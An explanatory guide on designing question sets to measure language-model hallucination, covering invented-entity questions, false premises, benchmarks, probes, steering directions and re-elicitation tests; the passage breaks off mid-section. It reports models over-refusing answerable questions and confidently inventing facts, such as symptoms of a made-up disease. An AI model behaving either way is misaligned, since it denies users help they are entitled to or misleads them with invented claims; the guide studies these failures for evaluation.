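# How to Build Question Sets That Test Language Models for Hallucination

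## What a hallucination question set measures

A hallucination question set is a collection of questions that researchers use to measure how often a language model presents false or invented information as fact. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, a study of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) used the questions "Is Sjögren's syndrome related to arthritis?", which is about a real disease, and "What are the early signs of Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder?", which is about an invented one. Llama 3 answered the second question by listing headaches, migraines and facial pain, often with numbness or weakness in the limbs, and it supplied an abbreviation for the disease, NOFD.

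With either question a model can answer correctly, invent something or abstain. What the response means depends on the question.

| | Correct answer | Invention | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sjögren's syndrome | The model has the knowledge and uses it | Hallucination | Over-refusal, if the model could have answered |
| Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder | Impossible, since there are no signs to name | Hallucination | The right response |

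A tester needs both rows because a model that refused every question would have a perfect record on invented diseases but be useless. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked six widely used models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, and found that the models that abstained most on these also tended to abstain more on real terms and names.

### Terms for responses and questions

A *hallucination* is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis, such as a claim that Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder, an invented disease, causes headaches. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses the word for any incorrect, contradictory or fabricated content, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for confident errors. The narrower sense suits a question set better because an admission of ignorance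 then counts as a separate result rather than a mistake.

A *confabulation* is a hallucination in which the model invents an answer because it has no usable knowledge of the subject. Llama 3's list of symptoms is an example. Other hallucinations occur even though the model has the knowledge. Kim and colleagues compare these to an old puzzle from psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. A model that makes this kind of error can answer the same question correctly when it is worded differently.

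*Abstention* is any response in which the model declines to answer, admits ignorance or says that the thing in question does not exist. After Ardoin and colleagues altered its internal activations, Llama 3 abstained by describing the invented disorder as apparently fictional. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum that includes partial abstention, as when a model says it cannot answer and then guesses. *Over-refusal* is abstention on a question that the model could have answered correctly. For example, a model may claim never to have heard of Sjögren's syndrome but describe it accurately when the question is worded differently.

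*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can recall from its training, without documents or search. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model uses parametric knowledge when it names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* without a search tool. A *factual control* is a question with a known answer that the tester includes to show what the model does when it has the knowledge. The question about Sjögren's syndrome is one.

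An *unanswerable question* has no correct answer. For example, nobody can list the signs of Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder, because it does not exist. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) includes an answerable question about who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer, Rod Steiger, is on the public record, but Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, confidently named somebody else. The question is still answerable even though the model lacked the answer.

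A *nonexistent entity* is an invented person, place, work, word or condition that a question treats as real, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", which Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked models about in *HalluLens*. A *false premise* is something untrue that a question takes for granted. The puzzle about the ark contains a false premise but no nonexistent entity, since Moses and the ark both appear in the Bible.

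All of this concerns questions that a model answers from parametric knowledge alone. A model can also depart from a document it has been given, for instance by adding a drug to its summary of a medical report. Bang and colleagues call this intrinsic hallucination and test it with separate tasks. Such tests require supplying texts and checking each answer against them, and their design is a separate subject.

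### Comparing models by their answers

Researchers use question sets in two ways. The more familiar is the behavioural benchmark, in which researchers ask several models the same kinds of questions and compare their answers. HalluLens, for example, reports results for thirteen models. For one of its tasks, Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and had a language model, called the *judge model*, label the tested models' answers. Their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was 96.7% accurate at recognising refusals and 95.6% accurate at recognising hallucinations.

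The labels yield a *hallucination rate*, the share of responses that count as hallucinations. The figure means little until one knows what it is a share of. Take two models from 2024 in HalluLens. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of the Wikipedia questions and GPT-4o refused 4.1%. Among the questions that each model did attempt, the hallucination rates were 48.4% and 45.2%, which makes the two look much alike. Multiplying by the share of questions attempted gives the rate over all questions:

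- Llama 3.1 8B: 0.169 × 0.484, or about 8%
- GPT-4o: 0.959 × 0.452, or about 43%

Llama looks far safer on this second count, but it also answered only 8.7% of the questions correctly, against 52.6% for GPT-4o. Jung and Gonen also divide by all questions, but their measure leaves out no correct answers because none are possible. All their questions concern things that do not exist, so any reply other than abstention is a hallucination.

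Bang and colleagues call refusals on the Wikipedia questions "false refusals" because they assume the models saw Wikipedia in training. This measure is close to over-refusal but not identical, because a model may have trained on a page and retained nothing usable from it, in which case it was right to refuse.

### Comparing activations

The other use of a question set is to study the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers record these activations on a contrastive set, which pairs prompts that the model can answer with prompts that it cannot. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, each with 2,048 activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). Kazei reads them at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer.

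From these numbers a researcher can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. One of Kazei's probes predicts whether the model is about to refuse or to give a wrong answer. Alternatively, the researcher can look for a direction in the space of activations by subtracting one average from another:

direction = mean activation on prompts the model cannot answer − mean activation on prompts it can answer

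Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it generates text, and it shows whether the direction affects the model's behaviour. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed such directions, each from 64 pairs of prompts, and could push a small Qwen model towards or away from abstention.

### AUROC

The usual measure of how well a probe or any other detector works is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose that a detector gives each question a score for how likely it is to be unanswerable. Whoever uses the detector must choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the unanswerable questions (the positives) and also raises more false alarms on the answerable ones (the negatives). The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives that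 set off a false alarm, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector ranks a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Suppose a detector scores two unanswerable questions 0.9 and 0.4, and two answerable ones 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair an unanswerable question with an answerable one, and the unanswerable question scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, here 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score answerable questions higher than unanswerable ones.

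A detector can achieve high accuracy by always predicting the larger group, but this does not raise its AUROC. Kazei's Qwen model answered 402 questions wrongly and refused 147. A detector that predicted "wrong" every time would be right on 73% of these 549 questions, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. Kazei's probe reached 0.944, but even a high AUROC does not show what the detector is responding to.

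### Why surface differences do more harm in a contrastive set

*Prompt style* is the form of a question: its template, instruction, length, language and task. The two disease questions at the start differ in style, since one calls for a yes or no and the other for a list. This hardly matters in a single pair. But if a whole set used yes-or-no questions for the real diseases and requests for lists for the invented ones, it would have a *stylistic confound*, a difference in wording, length or form that varies with the label and could explain the result. The rule "a question that begins with *What* concerns an invented disease" would then be a *shortcut*, because it gets the labels right from a surface difference instead of the property under study.

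A behavioural benchmark can tolerate some poor wording. Wording does affect the hallucination rate. When Jung and Gonen asked their six models outright whether an invented concept existed, the rate was 16.2%; when they asked what the concept meant, it was 33.4%. But a list of symptoms for a nonexistent disease is a hallucination however the question is phrased, and all the models faced the same phrasing. Poor wording can make the rate unrepresentative of other prompts and can favour one model over another, though the benchmark still counts hallucinations.

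A contrastive set can end up measuring the confound instead of the property under study. A probe is trained to find whatever separates the two groups, and the activations at the end of a question carry plenty of information about its text. Itai and colleagues point out that subtracting averages has the same weakness. Suppose, as a simplification, that each activation is the sum of a part that reflects knowledge and a part that reflects style. The difference between the averages is then the difference in knowledge plus the difference in style. Accidental differences in style shrink as the set grows, but a systematic difference stays at full strength however many questions with the same flaw are added.

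Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured how large this problem can be. SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, takes the two kinds from different sources. Probes on five models told them apart with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier that used only the words of the questions, without a language model, reached 0.87. On CREPE, a set of questions from one Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise, the words alone gave 0.59 and the probes 0.69 to 0.73. Wording may not explain the whole drop, because a false assumption buried in an ordinary question may also be harder to detect. Even so, the 0.99 on SelfAware is not a measure of how clearly a model represents answerability.

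Kazei reports how far a probe of the model's activations outperforms the best predictor built from features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the activations added 7.4 percentage points of accuracy in telling refusals from wrong answers. They added 2.4 points in telling correct answers from all other responses, which is within the noise.

### Three requirements

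The first requirement is to control difficulty. If a set contains only famous facts and events from after the model's training ended, separating correct answers from incorrect ones is almost the same as separating older questions from newer ones. Kazei added obscure facts from before the cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about later events, so the older questions now included many failures. A researcher who neglects difficulty may conclude that a model is truthful when the questions were just easy, or may mistake a signal in the activations for how famous a fact is for a signal of whether the model knows it.

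A question set must also separate answerable questions that are beyond the model's knowledge from questions that have no answer. In Wagner's experiments, a model's confidence in its own answer, measured by the probabilities it gave to the words, distinguished correct answers from wrong ones but barely distinguished wrong answers from replies to unanswerable questions. A probe for answerability distinguished the replies to unanswerable questions but grouped wrong answers with correct ones. If a set mixes the two kinds of question, its builder may conclude that a model can detect the limits of its own knowledge when it can detect only that some questions have no answer.

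A question's wording must not reveal its label. Itai and colleagues keep the sentence fixed and change one slot, for example by replacing the real title in "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" with an invented one, *Starlight Reverie*. Directions from such pairs affected abstention more than directions from two unrelated collections of prompts. If the wording reveals the label, a researcher may mistake a difference in question format, such as between a yes-or-no question and a request for a list, for a model's internal sign of ignorance.

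A question set can meet one requirement without meeting the others. The pair of novels keeps the wording constant, but it compares one of the most famous novels in English with a book that does not exist. A probe trained on many such pairs could be responding to the book's fame, its existence or whether the model has learned the answer. Asking the same question about a real but little-read novel helps separate these explanations, because that question has an answer the model may well not have learned.

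## Separating questions the model cannot answer from questions nobody can

When a language model cannot name a novel's author, either it has not learned the answer or the novel does not exist. Question-set builders can separate these cases by checking whether each question has an answer and whether the model being tested has learned it.

| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know the answer |
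|---|---|---|
| An answer exists | Easy real fact: "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" | Obscure real fact: "Who played flute on *Living in the Material World*?" |
| No answer exists | Impossible | Nonexistent entity: "Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*?" |

The flute question, about a 1973 George Harrison album, is one that Bang and colleagues give as an example of the short Wikipedia questions in HalluLens. One model may answer it easily while another may be unable to answer it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks sort questions only by properties of the question, which are the same for every model, so they don't show why a particular model cannot answer. A builder can therefore fill in the rows without running any model, but has to test each model to fill in the columns.

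### Other kinds of unanswerable question

Questions about nonexistent entities are only one kind of question that nobody can answer. The kinds differ in what a good response looks like and in what a failure means.

| Kind | Example | Right response | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy real fact | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? | Answer | An error or over-refusal despite knowledge |
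| Obscure real fact | Who played flute on *Living in the Material World*? | Answer if possible, otherwise admit ignorance | The model guesses when its knowledge runs out |
| Nonexistent entity | Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*? | Say that it knows of no such novel | The model takes a name as proof that the thing exists |
| False premise about a real thing | Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity? | Correct the premise: the prize cited the photoelectric effect | The model goes along with the question |
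| Future event | Who will win the 2038 World Cup? | Say that it has not happened yet | The model presents a prediction as a fact |
| Missing detail | My dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much do I give her? | Ask what the dog weighs | The model makes up the missing detail |
| No scientific consensus | What is dark matter made of? | Say that nobody knows, and describe the main candidates | The model presents a hypothesis as settled |
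| Matter of taste | Which Beatles album is the best? | Say that opinions differ, and offer a view only as a view | The model presents an opinion as a fact |

The questions of what dark matter consists of and which team will win in 2038 presumably have answers, but they count as unanswerable because nobody can give an answer today or mark one as correct. This label expires once the answer is known, so the builder should date it. The result of last month's election, by contrast, is already public. A model whose training ended earlier lacks that information, just as another model may lack the name of the person who played the flute.

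A question with a false premise can test whether a model will correct the premise only when the model has learned the relevant fact. A model that hasn't learned why Einstein won the Nobel Prize can't correct a question that assumes he won it for relativity, so the set should also include a direct question about why he won. The premise must also be clearly false. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) gives "Why is CO₂ composed of oxygen?" as an example of a false premise, but carbon dioxide does contain oxygen, so a model that explains the formula has arguably made no mistake.

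Questions with a missing detail are easy to make from complete ones. Itai and colleagues have a language model find the phrase that limits a question to one answer, such as a year or a place. In one version of the procedure, the model drops that phrase and replaces the subject with a name that several well-known things share. Dropping the year would turn a question about the Best Actor award at the 1968 ceremony into one about the Best Actor award in general, which has dozens of correct answers. The right response is then to ask which year the user means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models rarely asked clarifying questions and almost never refused, even though they could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it.

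Given that result, a model that invents the weight of a dog may still have detected that the weight was missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar finding for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models had an internal sense of whether a problem was solvable but did not abstain when it wasn't. A made-up answer is therefore evidence only about the model's behaviour. To find out whether the model detected the flaw in a question, the tester can ask it separately whether the question is answerable as it stands.

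*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) suggests that these failures can also be read as correct or plausible answers to a question the user did not ask. A model that names *Abbey Road* as the best Beatles album may have answered the question of which album most people like. This reading helps with labelling because an annotator can write down which question the response would fit. It works less well for nonexistent entities, because a list of symptoms for an invented disease often doesn't answer any similar question.

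### "I don't know" and "that does not exist"

To answer "I don't know" truthfully, a model only has to detect that it has no usable knowledge of the subject. Answering "that does not exist" makes a claim about the world rather than about the model, so the model also needs grounds for concluding that it would have learned about the thing if it were real.

A model sometimes has excellent grounds for rejecting a question's premise. Mars has two known moons, and a model that has learned this can flatly reject a question about the discovery of a third. The grounds are weaker for novels because nobody has a complete list of them. A model with no information about *Starlight Reverie* has reason to doubt that the book exists, but it cannot rule out a small print run in 1962.

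The difference matters most for obscure real things. If a tester asks about a forgotten but real novel, "I don't know" is correct and "there is no such novel" is false. Both count as abstention under the usual definition, so a judge model should record denials of existence separately. Otherwise a model that denies the existence of everything unfamiliar will get a perfect score on invented entities and lose no points on obscure real ones. A common abstention method estimates how uncertain the model's answer is and rejects the question above some threshold. Wagner makes the related criticism that this method treats a lack of support as a reason to reject.

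When a question has a false premise, answering "I don't know" is weaker than correcting the premise. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity has invented nothing, but the user still believes the false premise.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose that a set consists of equal thirds of easy facts, obscure facts and nonexistent entities. Two models produce the following hallucination rates, each a share of all the questions of that kind:

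| | Easy | Obscure | Nonexistent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 70% | 3% | 25% |
| Model B | 2% | 33% | 40% | 25% |

The overall figure is 25 for both model A, (2 + 70 + 3) / 3, and model B, (2 + 33 + 40) / 3. But someone who researches minor historical figures should avoid model A, because it makes up answers about most obscure subjects. A pharmacist whose customers garble drug names should worry more about model B, which accepts two in five invented names.

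The tie also depends on dividing the questions into equal thirds, and a builder who chose other proportions could put either model ahead. If half the questions were about nonexistent entities, a quarter about easy facts and a quarter about obscure facts, model A would score 19.5% and model B 28.8%. If half were about obscure facts and a quarter about each of the other two types, A would score 36.3% and B 27%.

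Separate hallucination rates do not distinguish correct answers from abstentions. Model B does not hallucinate on 67% of the obscure questions, but it may have answered all of those correctly or abstained on every one. Its rate may therefore be lower than Model A's because it has more knowledge or only because it abstains more often. The results for each kind of question should include the shares of correct answers and abstentions.

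Real models can differ in this way too. In Bang and colleagues' HalluLens results, Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, hallucinated on 65.6% of all the short Wikipedia questions, while GPT-4o did so on 43.3%. On questions about nonexistent entities, Qwen hallucinated 29.6% of the time and GPT-4o 42.3%. Jung and Gonen argue that behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts behaviour on rare real ones, which would make a model like A unusual, but a builder needs to include obscure facts to check whether a model is like A.

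### How existing sets divide the ground

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues separate hallucinations by cause and distinguish them from factual errors. They do not count a false answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training data. For example, a model that finished training before the Paris Games and names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics would be out of date but not hallucinating. This definition is narrower than counting every false statement that a model presents as fact, and it is harder to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data.

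They avoid this problem by relying on Wikipedia. Besides the short questions, a task called LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for answers of at least a paragraph. A language model breaks each answer into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 76.8% of cases. A third task covers nonexistent entities.

Nonexistent entities get their own score, while easy and obscure facts share one. Readers can still separate easy facts from obscure ones in the full results, because the short questions come in equal numbers from ten levels of difficulty. Models generally refused more often on the harder levels and hallucinated more when they did answer. Results also varied by type of nonexistent entity. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the invented animals, plants, bacteria and medicines as real but only 18.7% of the invented businesses, events and products.

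Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, divide hallucinations into four dimensions by the stage at which the model goes wrong:

- Knowledge error: the model has learned something false or outdated.
- Knowledge missing: the model lacks the information.
- Reasoning error: the model has the facts but combines them badly.
- Instruction-following error: the model breaks an explicit constraint, such as a word limit.

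Separating wrong knowledge from missing knowledge improves on the simple scheme, which puts both under "does not know". A model that is missing a fact might detect the gap, but a model that has learned a falsehood has no gap to detect, and so has no means of admitting ignorance.

The "knowledge missing" part mixes questions nobody can answer with questions some models can. Its 2,078 items include 410 about fictional things, 536 about private or internal matters, 275 about recent events and 857 from specialist fields. Only the fictional items are impossible for anyone to answer. The recent ones draw on news and paper abstracts from March to November 2025, which models trained later may know, and the specialist ones include science exam questions that many models can answer. The published rates for this part run from 5.6% for GPT-5.2 to 18.4% for Llama 3 8B, and they do not distinguish inventing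 details about a fictional university from getting a biology question wrong.

Wu and colleagues also define the hallucination rate as 100 minus the model's score. An overly long response therefore raises the rate, and when a question has a reference answer, "I don't know" counts against the model just as a made-up answer would.

PRISM provides good evidence for reporting each kind separately. Across 24 models, the rankings for wrong knowledge and missing knowledge had a correlation of only 0.46, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Training can also reduce hallucination on one dimension while increasing it on another. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked mathematical reasoning, its hallucination rate on mathematics fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, but its rate on missing knowledge rose from 12.0% to 29.6%.

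*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of unanswerable questions. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 of them, including one about a dog's prednisone. It sorts the datasets into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstains when it should.

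Results depended heavily on the type of question. Models scored nearly perfectly on one collection of unsolved problems and future events, but close to zero on medical questions with all patient details removed. Scores were low or erratic on questions with false premises, questions of taste and questions with missing context. More accurate models abstained more often on mathematics problems with the context removed, but less often on questions whose answers had recently changed.

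Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often supplied the missing context themselves. All the tested models date from the period of GPT-4o and o1 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date, but missing information is still a problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions, although they did well on the solvable ones.

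AbstentionBench's breadth limits what its scores show. The judge model labels each response only as an abstention or not, and it counts admissions of ignorance, requests for clarification and objections to the question all as abstentions. The score for false premises therefore does not show how often a model corrected the premise. The question labels are also binary. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) argues that this leaves no place for a question that has an answer the model cannot find, such as a very hard mathematics problem.

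In the group for outdated information, Kirichenko and colleagues mark a question as unanswerable if its answer changed between the October and December 2024 versions of a dataset. But the new answer is public, so the question belongs with those about facts a given model has not learned. A model trained in 2026 may know the new answer, and the benchmark would then penalise it for answering correctly.

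*Abstain-R1* (2026) left out SelfAware because its questions cover several types and aren't labeled by type. According to the paper, SelfAware has 1,032 unanswerable questions that three annotators unanimously accepted, on subjects from philosophy to personal taste. Recording each question's type when it enters the set takes almost no effort and avoids this problem.

*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reports how often Llama 3 8B abstained on different kinds of unanswerable questions. Under a baseline method labelled "IDK", the model abstained on 78.4% of questions about synthetic entities, but on only 49.8% of questions with false premises and 50.9% of questions in SelfAware. One explanation the paper offers is that familiar subjects create an illusion of knowledge. After fine-tuning with R-Tuning, a method that teaches models to refuse, all three figures rose above 90%. Answerable questions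 are also needed to tell how much of this gain comes from better recognition of unanswerable questions and how much from a general readiness to refuse.

### One direction for several kinds of question

The differences between kinds of unanswerable question would matter less to researchers who study activations if a model's activations contained a single sign of unanswerability. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) looked for such a sign in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They gave each model a passage and a question, and called the question unanswerable if the passage did not contain the answer. They used four datasets (SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue), with 4,000 examples from each, half of them unanswerable.

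They subtracted averages at every layer and at several token positions, which produced many candidate directions. The prompt told the model to write "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer, so they added each candidate to the activations and measured how much it favoured "un", the first token of that word:

steering score = average of log [p(un) / (1 − p(un))]

Here p(un) is the probability that the model writes "un" next. They kept the direction with the highest score. They called a new question unanswerable if its activations lay farther along this direction than a threshold.

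The results are reported as F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged questions that were flagged correctly with the share of questions needing a flag that received one. The scores are averaged over the answerable and unanswerable classes, so guessing on a balanced set gives about 50 and a perfect score is 100. When tested on the dataset it came from, a direction scored 83.7 on average in Llama and 82.4 in Gemma.

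Directions also carried over to the other three datasets, as long as the researchers reset the threshold for each one. Llama's direction from SQuAD 2.0 scored only 48.6 on MuSiQue with the old threshold and 77.0 with a new one. With reset thresholds, directions from another dataset performed just 2.6% worse on average than directions from the dataset being tested. The F1 was between 71.3 and 78.7 on SelfAware, and between 59.1 and 61.9 on CREPE, the Reddit questions with false premises.

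The direction transfers well among the four datasets, but all four contain the same kind of unanswerable question, in which a text lacks the required information. Only SelfAware and CREPE test whether the direction extends to other kinds. SelfAware is a weak test because its labels can largely be predicted from the questions' wording. The direction was not fitted to that wording, which makes the result more credible, but vague or speculative phrasing might still move the activations along it. On CREPE, where wording predicts the labels much less well, little of the effect remains.

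The direction may also represent the model's tendency to abstain rather than whether a question can be answered. Lavi and colleagues selected it for how strongly it made the model write "unanswerable", and at full strength it made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. This result fits either interpretation, because a model that wrongly treated every question as unanswerable would also abstain on all of them.

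Other figures suggest that the direction reflects more than the final decision to abstain. Under the prompt that invited abstention, Llama abstained on 41.9% of the unanswerable RepLiQA questions, while the direction identified 96.1% of them, so it must have flagged many questions that the model answered. But those questions may have produced a tendency to abstain that was too weak to change the response.

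Comparing unanswerable questions that the model answered with answerable questions on which it abstained would help settle whether the direction tracks answerability or abstention. The unanswerable questions should lie further along the direction if it tracks answerability, and the answerable ones should if it tracks abstention. A comparison with requests that models decline for other reasons would also help, and *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* poses that question for impossible operations and harmful requests. The results so far support a shared signal, closely tied to abstention, that a passage lacks an answer, but they do not establish one signal for everything that nobody can answer.

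### Choosing kinds to suit the claim

A set should contain the kind of question that the claim is about, together with any other kind that would expose a different explanation for the same score. This leads to different sets for different claims:

- To show that a model recognises the limits of its own knowledge, use real facts, some of which this model knows and some of which it does not. Questions about dark matter do not help, because a model can learn from its training text that everyone is uncertain about dark matter.
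- To show that a model can tell real things from invented ones, put nonexistent entities next to obscure real ones, so that a model cannot succeed by rejecting whatever is unfamiliar.
- To show that a model corrects its users, use false premises about facts that it has already stated correctly. Ask the same questions with true premises as well, to catch a model that contradicts everybody.
- To show that activations contain a general sign of unanswerability, use several kinds and keep at least one out of the data that produces the direction. Impossible operations are useful here. Division by zero and division by two can differ by a single character, and the rules of arithmetic settle which one has an answer.

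A single overall rate is needed only for a claim about how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. The question set must then include each kind of question in the same proportion as users ask it. A builder who does not know those proportions should publish a separate rate for each kind and leave out the overall rate.

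## Testing what a particular model knows

One model may have learned who played the flute on *Living in the Material World*, and another may not have. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such knowledge differs between three open-weight models of similar size: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. It compared the models in pairs on two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair knew the answer to, both knew about 82% on TriviaQA and 64% on Natural Questions.

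A ready-made list of "facts that language models know" will be partly wrong for any given model. This affects probes as well as benchmarks. Simhi and colleagues found that a probe detected a model's hallucinations better when they trained it on questions sorted by whether that model knew the answers than on a general dataset.

A single wrong answer does not prove that a model doesn't know a fact. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in all six tries. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, the model answered "Arctic fox". A tester who used only the second prompt would have recorded the fact as unknown.

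### Asking the same question in many ways

Researchers often don't check whether rewording a question would correct a model's error. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident error. About 15% of the 91, including some of that 35%, passed the audit's filters on definition and uncertainty and concluded that models needed outside knowledge or retraining to correct their errors. In about three quarters of that 15%, the researchers had not tested whether rewording the question would be enough.

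They also surveyed a small sample of 24 first authors of such papers before showing them the proposal. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen chose whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it as one of the most important ways to classify hallucinations.

The remedy that Kim and colleagues propose is a re-elicitation test, which tries to draw the correct answer out of the model by other means. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions with short, unambiguous answers from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The models had no documents or search. The test runs as follows:

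1. Ask the question in its original wording. If the answer is correct, label the question "no hallucination".
2. Otherwise, prepare 30 paraphrases that keep the meaning and add no hints.
3. Combine each paraphrase with several instructions. Three of them ask for nothing but the answer, for example "Return a concise answer only. No explanation." A second version of the test adds a fourth, which tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain.
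4. Run each combination under five decoding settings, which control how the model picks its next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The other four settings pick at random, with more or less freedom to choose improbable tokens.
5. Mark each response as correct, uncertain or wrong.

The full grid has 30 × 3 × 5 = 450 conditions, or 600 with the fourth instruction. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them for changes in meaning and hints at the answer. They also compared the probability each model assigned to the correct answer after a paraphrase and after the original question. The difference centred on zero, so the paraphrases did not generally reveal the answer.

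If the first answer was not correct, the question gets one of three labels. In the rules below, *c* stands for any condition, including the original prompt.

| Label | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | ∃*c*: correct(*c*) | At least one response is correct |
| Expressed uncertainty | ∀*c*: not correct(*c*), and ∃*c*: uncertain(*c*) | No response is correct, but at least one is uncertain |
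| Confabulation | ∀*c*: not correct(*c*) and not uncertain(*c*) | Every response is a confident error |

Semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, but expressed uncertainty does not. Expressed uncertainty includes both abstentions and hedged guesses such as "I am not sure but maybe". Here, "confabulation" means a test result that is evidence of a lack of usable knowledge, though the word's general sense implies that this lack is the cause.

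These rules rank a correct response above an uncertain one. As a result, if a model says "I don't know" to the original question but answers one paraphrase correctly, the formal rule labels this a semantic illusion, and so a hallucination, even if the model never stated anything false. This is actually over-refusal. A builder can avoid confusing the two by recording the response to the original prompt separately from the label.

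### How many tries are enough

Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases, with greedy decoding or only slight randomness. They compared the labels from smaller sets of paraphrases with the labels from all 30. At ten, the agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

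If two sets of labels would agree on half the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.8 means that they agree on 90%. The ten paraphrases came from the same pool of 30, so this result shows that more paraphrases of the same sort would change few labels, but not that the labels are right.

Ten tries can still miss knowledge, because most recoverable questions are hard to recover. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on 17% of the variants and Llama on 13%. If each try succeeded independently at that rate, the chance that ten would all fail is:

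- Gemma: (1 − 0.17)¹⁰ = 0.83¹⁰, or about 0.16
- Llama: (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ = 0.87¹⁰, or about 0.25

A test with ten tries would thus mislabel roughly one in six typical recoverable questions for Gemma and one in four for Llama. Thirty tries would reduce those error rates to 0.4% and 1.5%.

Kim and colleagues report that 18% to 24% of labels moved from confabulation to semantic illusion, depending on the number of paraphrases. This range is numerically close to the 16% and 25% but has a different denominator. It appears to be a share of the questions labelled as confabulations, while the 16% and 25% are shares of the recoverable questions.

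With ten paraphrases and no invitation to say "I don't know", of every 100 questions that the models first got wrong, 62 were labelled semantic illusions, 36 confabulations and 2 expressed uncertainty. If ten tries miss 16% of recoverable questions, those 62 are 84% of the recoverable total, which would be about 74. The other 12 would have been labelled confabulations, making a third of those 36 labels wrong. With Llama's miss rate of 25%, the same calculation gives 21 wrong labels out of 36, or 57%.

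The reported relabelling is lower than either figure. One reason may be the limited pool. A success rate of 17% corresponds to five of the 30 paraphrases, and ten drawn from that pool miss all five only 11% of the time. Trying each paraphrase with several instructions and decoding settings also gives the model more chances to succeed. Finally, the median doesn't show how much success rates vary between questions. A question with a 50% success rate will almost always be detected within ten tries, whereas one with a 1% rate will usually fail all thirty (0.99³⁰ is 0.74) and so never be relabelled.

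The confabulation rate is an upper bound on how much the model cannot recall, because another paraphrase can draw out a correct answer and turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion. Later failures cannot turn it back into a confabulation, so the measured rate can only stay the same or fall as the tester adds conditions.

The bound assumes that correct answers come from knowledge, so one correct answer in ten tries is too weak a criterion when a question has few plausible answers. For example, TriviaQA includes a question about which ocean the Java Trench is part of. A model that guessed evenly among five oceans would name the right one at least once in ten independent tries 89% of the time, and the test would count this as accessible knowledge.

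### Inviting the model to say "I don't know"

The fourth instruction, which invites the model to admit uncertainty, changed the labels dramatically. These are shares of the questions that the models first got wrong, using ten paraphrases:

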